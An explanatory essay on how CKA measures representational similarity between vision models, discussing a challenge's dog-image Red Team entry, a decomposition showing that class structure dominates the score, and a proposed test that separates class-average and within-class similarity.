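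It is also unclear how many of the 141 models were trained only on ImageNet-1k, because neither the challenge page nor the five accepted reports give a number. The 20 models in the set with blurring steps all have "in1k" in their checkpoint names, which suggests but does not prove ImageNet-1k training. The other 121 models could differ. The challenge is therefore better evidence about how CKA behaves than about ImageNet-1k training.

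### One thousand pictures of dogs

The same team won the Red Team track with pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. The Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* reports a Red score of 0.554. The score is 1 minus the average CKA across the models, so the average CKA was about 0.45.

The team started with all 6,250 validation images from 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid. They ran the images through 25 models, chosen to represent the main architectures and image sizes on the list, and kept the 5,000 images on which these models disagreed most. They then ran a search that swapped images in and out hundreds of thousands of times to find the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA.

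The team's explanation is that any good ImageNet classifier separates dogs from cars and furniture, so even very different networks have a high CKA on a varied set of images. Among dogs, this shared structure largely disappears, leaving how each network arranges similar animals. The team expects this arrangement to differ between architectures, with convolutional networks relying more on texture and ViTs more on pose and outline. *Dogs aren't Cars* concludes that CKA over many categories measures shared ability at the task more than shared representation.

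The dog entry's score alone does not show how much using a single category contributed. The Re-Align Workshop's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026) reached 0.545, only 0.01 lower, with 700 ObjectNet and 300 ImageNet images and no restriction to one category. It measured how strongly models disagreed about each image, then chose images that caused different kinds of disagreement. Taking only the 1,000 images with the most disagreement scored 0.478, so careful selection accounts for a good part of such results. The dog entry does not report scores for randomly chosen dogs or for a mixed set optimised in the same way. Either would help to isolate the effect of category.

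The ObjectNet and dog images probably lower CKA for different reasons. ObjectNet images are unlike the training photographs, and Kapoor and colleagues found that late layers are less similar on unfamiliar images. The dog images come from the ImageNet validation set and mostly show breeds that ImageNet classifiers learn to tell apart, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their low CKA.

De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from texture images in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. They used information imbalance to compare VGG-19 with three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT) on 5,640 images of each kind. They reported 1 minus the imbalance for the best-matching pair of layers, so higher values mean more similarity.

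| Test images | VGG-19 and the transformers |
|---|---|
| Simple black-and-white patterns | Very low |
| Synthetic textures based on photographs | Low |
| Photographs of natural textures | About 0.5 |
| ImageNet photographs of objects | About 0.75 |

The transformers were quite similar to one another on all these images. De Paolis and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture, but they tested only one convolutional network, and it was trained differently from the transformers. Still, the result shows that the same networks can seem quite similar or almost unrelated, depending on the images.

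### How categories can dominate CKA

The dog entry's argument starts by splitting a layer's table into two parts:

X = M + W

Each row of M is the average representation of that image's class, and each row of W is the image's deviation from this average. The image-by-image table of dot products is then

XXᵀ = MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ

If all the images belong to one class, every row of M is the same. Centring then makes M zero, which leaves only WWᵀ, the variation within the class.

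In an idealised case, the centred tables of two networks are C + R₁ and C + R₂. C is a category part that both networks share, and R₁ and R₂ are remainders unrelated to C and to each other. Suppose that C has a squared norm of 9 and each remainder has a squared norm of 1. The products of unrelated parts add up to zero in CKA's numerator, so

CKA = 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

Without the category part, the numerator is 0 and so is CKA. The two cases use the same two networks and differ only in the images.

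If the remainders have a similarity of r instead of 0, CKA is (9 + r)/10 with the category part and r without it.

| Similarity of the remainders | CKA with the category part | CKA without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a varied image set, differences in similarity within categories can therefore only move the score between 0.9 and 1. Two copies of ResNet-50 could score 0.95 and a ResNet and a ViT 0.90, even though the two copies' representations of individual dogs are fairly similar and those of the ResNet and ViT are not similar at all.

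CKA gives more weight to variance concentrated in a few directions, so a ratio of nine to one is possible even when differences between classes account for less than nine tenths of a layer's variance. Suppose differences between ten classes make up half of the variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and differences within classes make up the other half, spread evenly over 900. The squared norms of the two parts are then proportional to 9 × (0.5/9)² and 900 × (0.5/900)², a ratio of 100 to 1. If two layers share only the between-class part, their CKA is 0.99.

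With 1,000 equally distinct classes, the category variance would be spread over 999 directions. The ratio would be about 0.9 to 1, and CKA would fall to 0.47. Real classes are not equally distinct, since dogs as a group differ greatly from vehicles, so the true effect should lie between these extremes. Still, categories should dominate most when they are few and very different.

*Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports that a mixed set of convolutional networks and ViTs had an average CKA of 0.96 on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, but only 0.75 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 0.68 on the hidden images. Sample size cannot explain the gap between Imagenette and CIFAR-100, because both scores used 500 images. CIFAR-100's low resolution could, because enlarging such small images may affect ViTs and convolutional networks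 differently.

### Whether category structure should count

One reply to the dog result is that category structure is part of what the networks learn, so a similarity measure should include it. ImageNet-1k training teaches a network to sort photographs into classes, and two networks that do this in the same way have something important in common, so it would be odd to call their similarity an artefact.

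The labels also don't specify how similar the classes are to each other. By the labels alone, a beagle is as different from a wolf as it is from a lorry. If AlexNet and a ViT both place beagles closer to wolves than to lorries, they have learned this from the photographs. CKA is sensitive to these distances, so a high score can reflect more than the ability to classify.

Two models can both be accurate on ImageNet-1k and still have a low CKA, as Ciernik and colleagues found for many pairs. The Re-Align Workshop's *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* (2026) found 20 models on the challenge list with an average CKA of only 0.087, using 2,048 ImageNet validation images and the unbiased estimator. That entry preprocessed the images the same way for every model, which may have lowered some scores. Even so, such a set should be hard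 to find if shared categories always dominated CKA.

Bo and colleagues' results also seem to support the reply, because CKA and Procrustes track behaviour better than more flexible measures do. But this evidence is partly circular, because most of their behavioural tests compare decisions about classes, which favours measures that depend heavily on class structure.

The reply is convincing on whether two networks organise the world's objects similarly, since a high CKA on varied images is good evidence of that. It is weaker on whether they use the same features, for which a high CKA is poor evidence, because networks can separate dogs from cars by texture, outline or background and still produce similar distances between classes.

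The dog pictures do not completely separate the two questions, because they come from 125 classes that networks trained on ImageNet-1k learn to distinguish. *Dogs aren't Cars* therefore goes too far in claiming that the restriction removes the category signal "entirely". A cleaner test would use the ordinary validation images but calculate two scores for each pair of layers, one from the class averages M and one from the deviations W. Both scores would need an unbiased estimator, since ImageNet-1k has only 50 validation images per class.

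This test would be most informative if run on every layer of a network. The challenge used one specified layer per model, typically near the output, where class structure is strongest. Early layers mostly represent edges, colours and textures, so removing the class averages should change their scores much less. If so, a map of W between the layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 would closely resemble an ordinary CKA map near the input and differ from it more towards the output.
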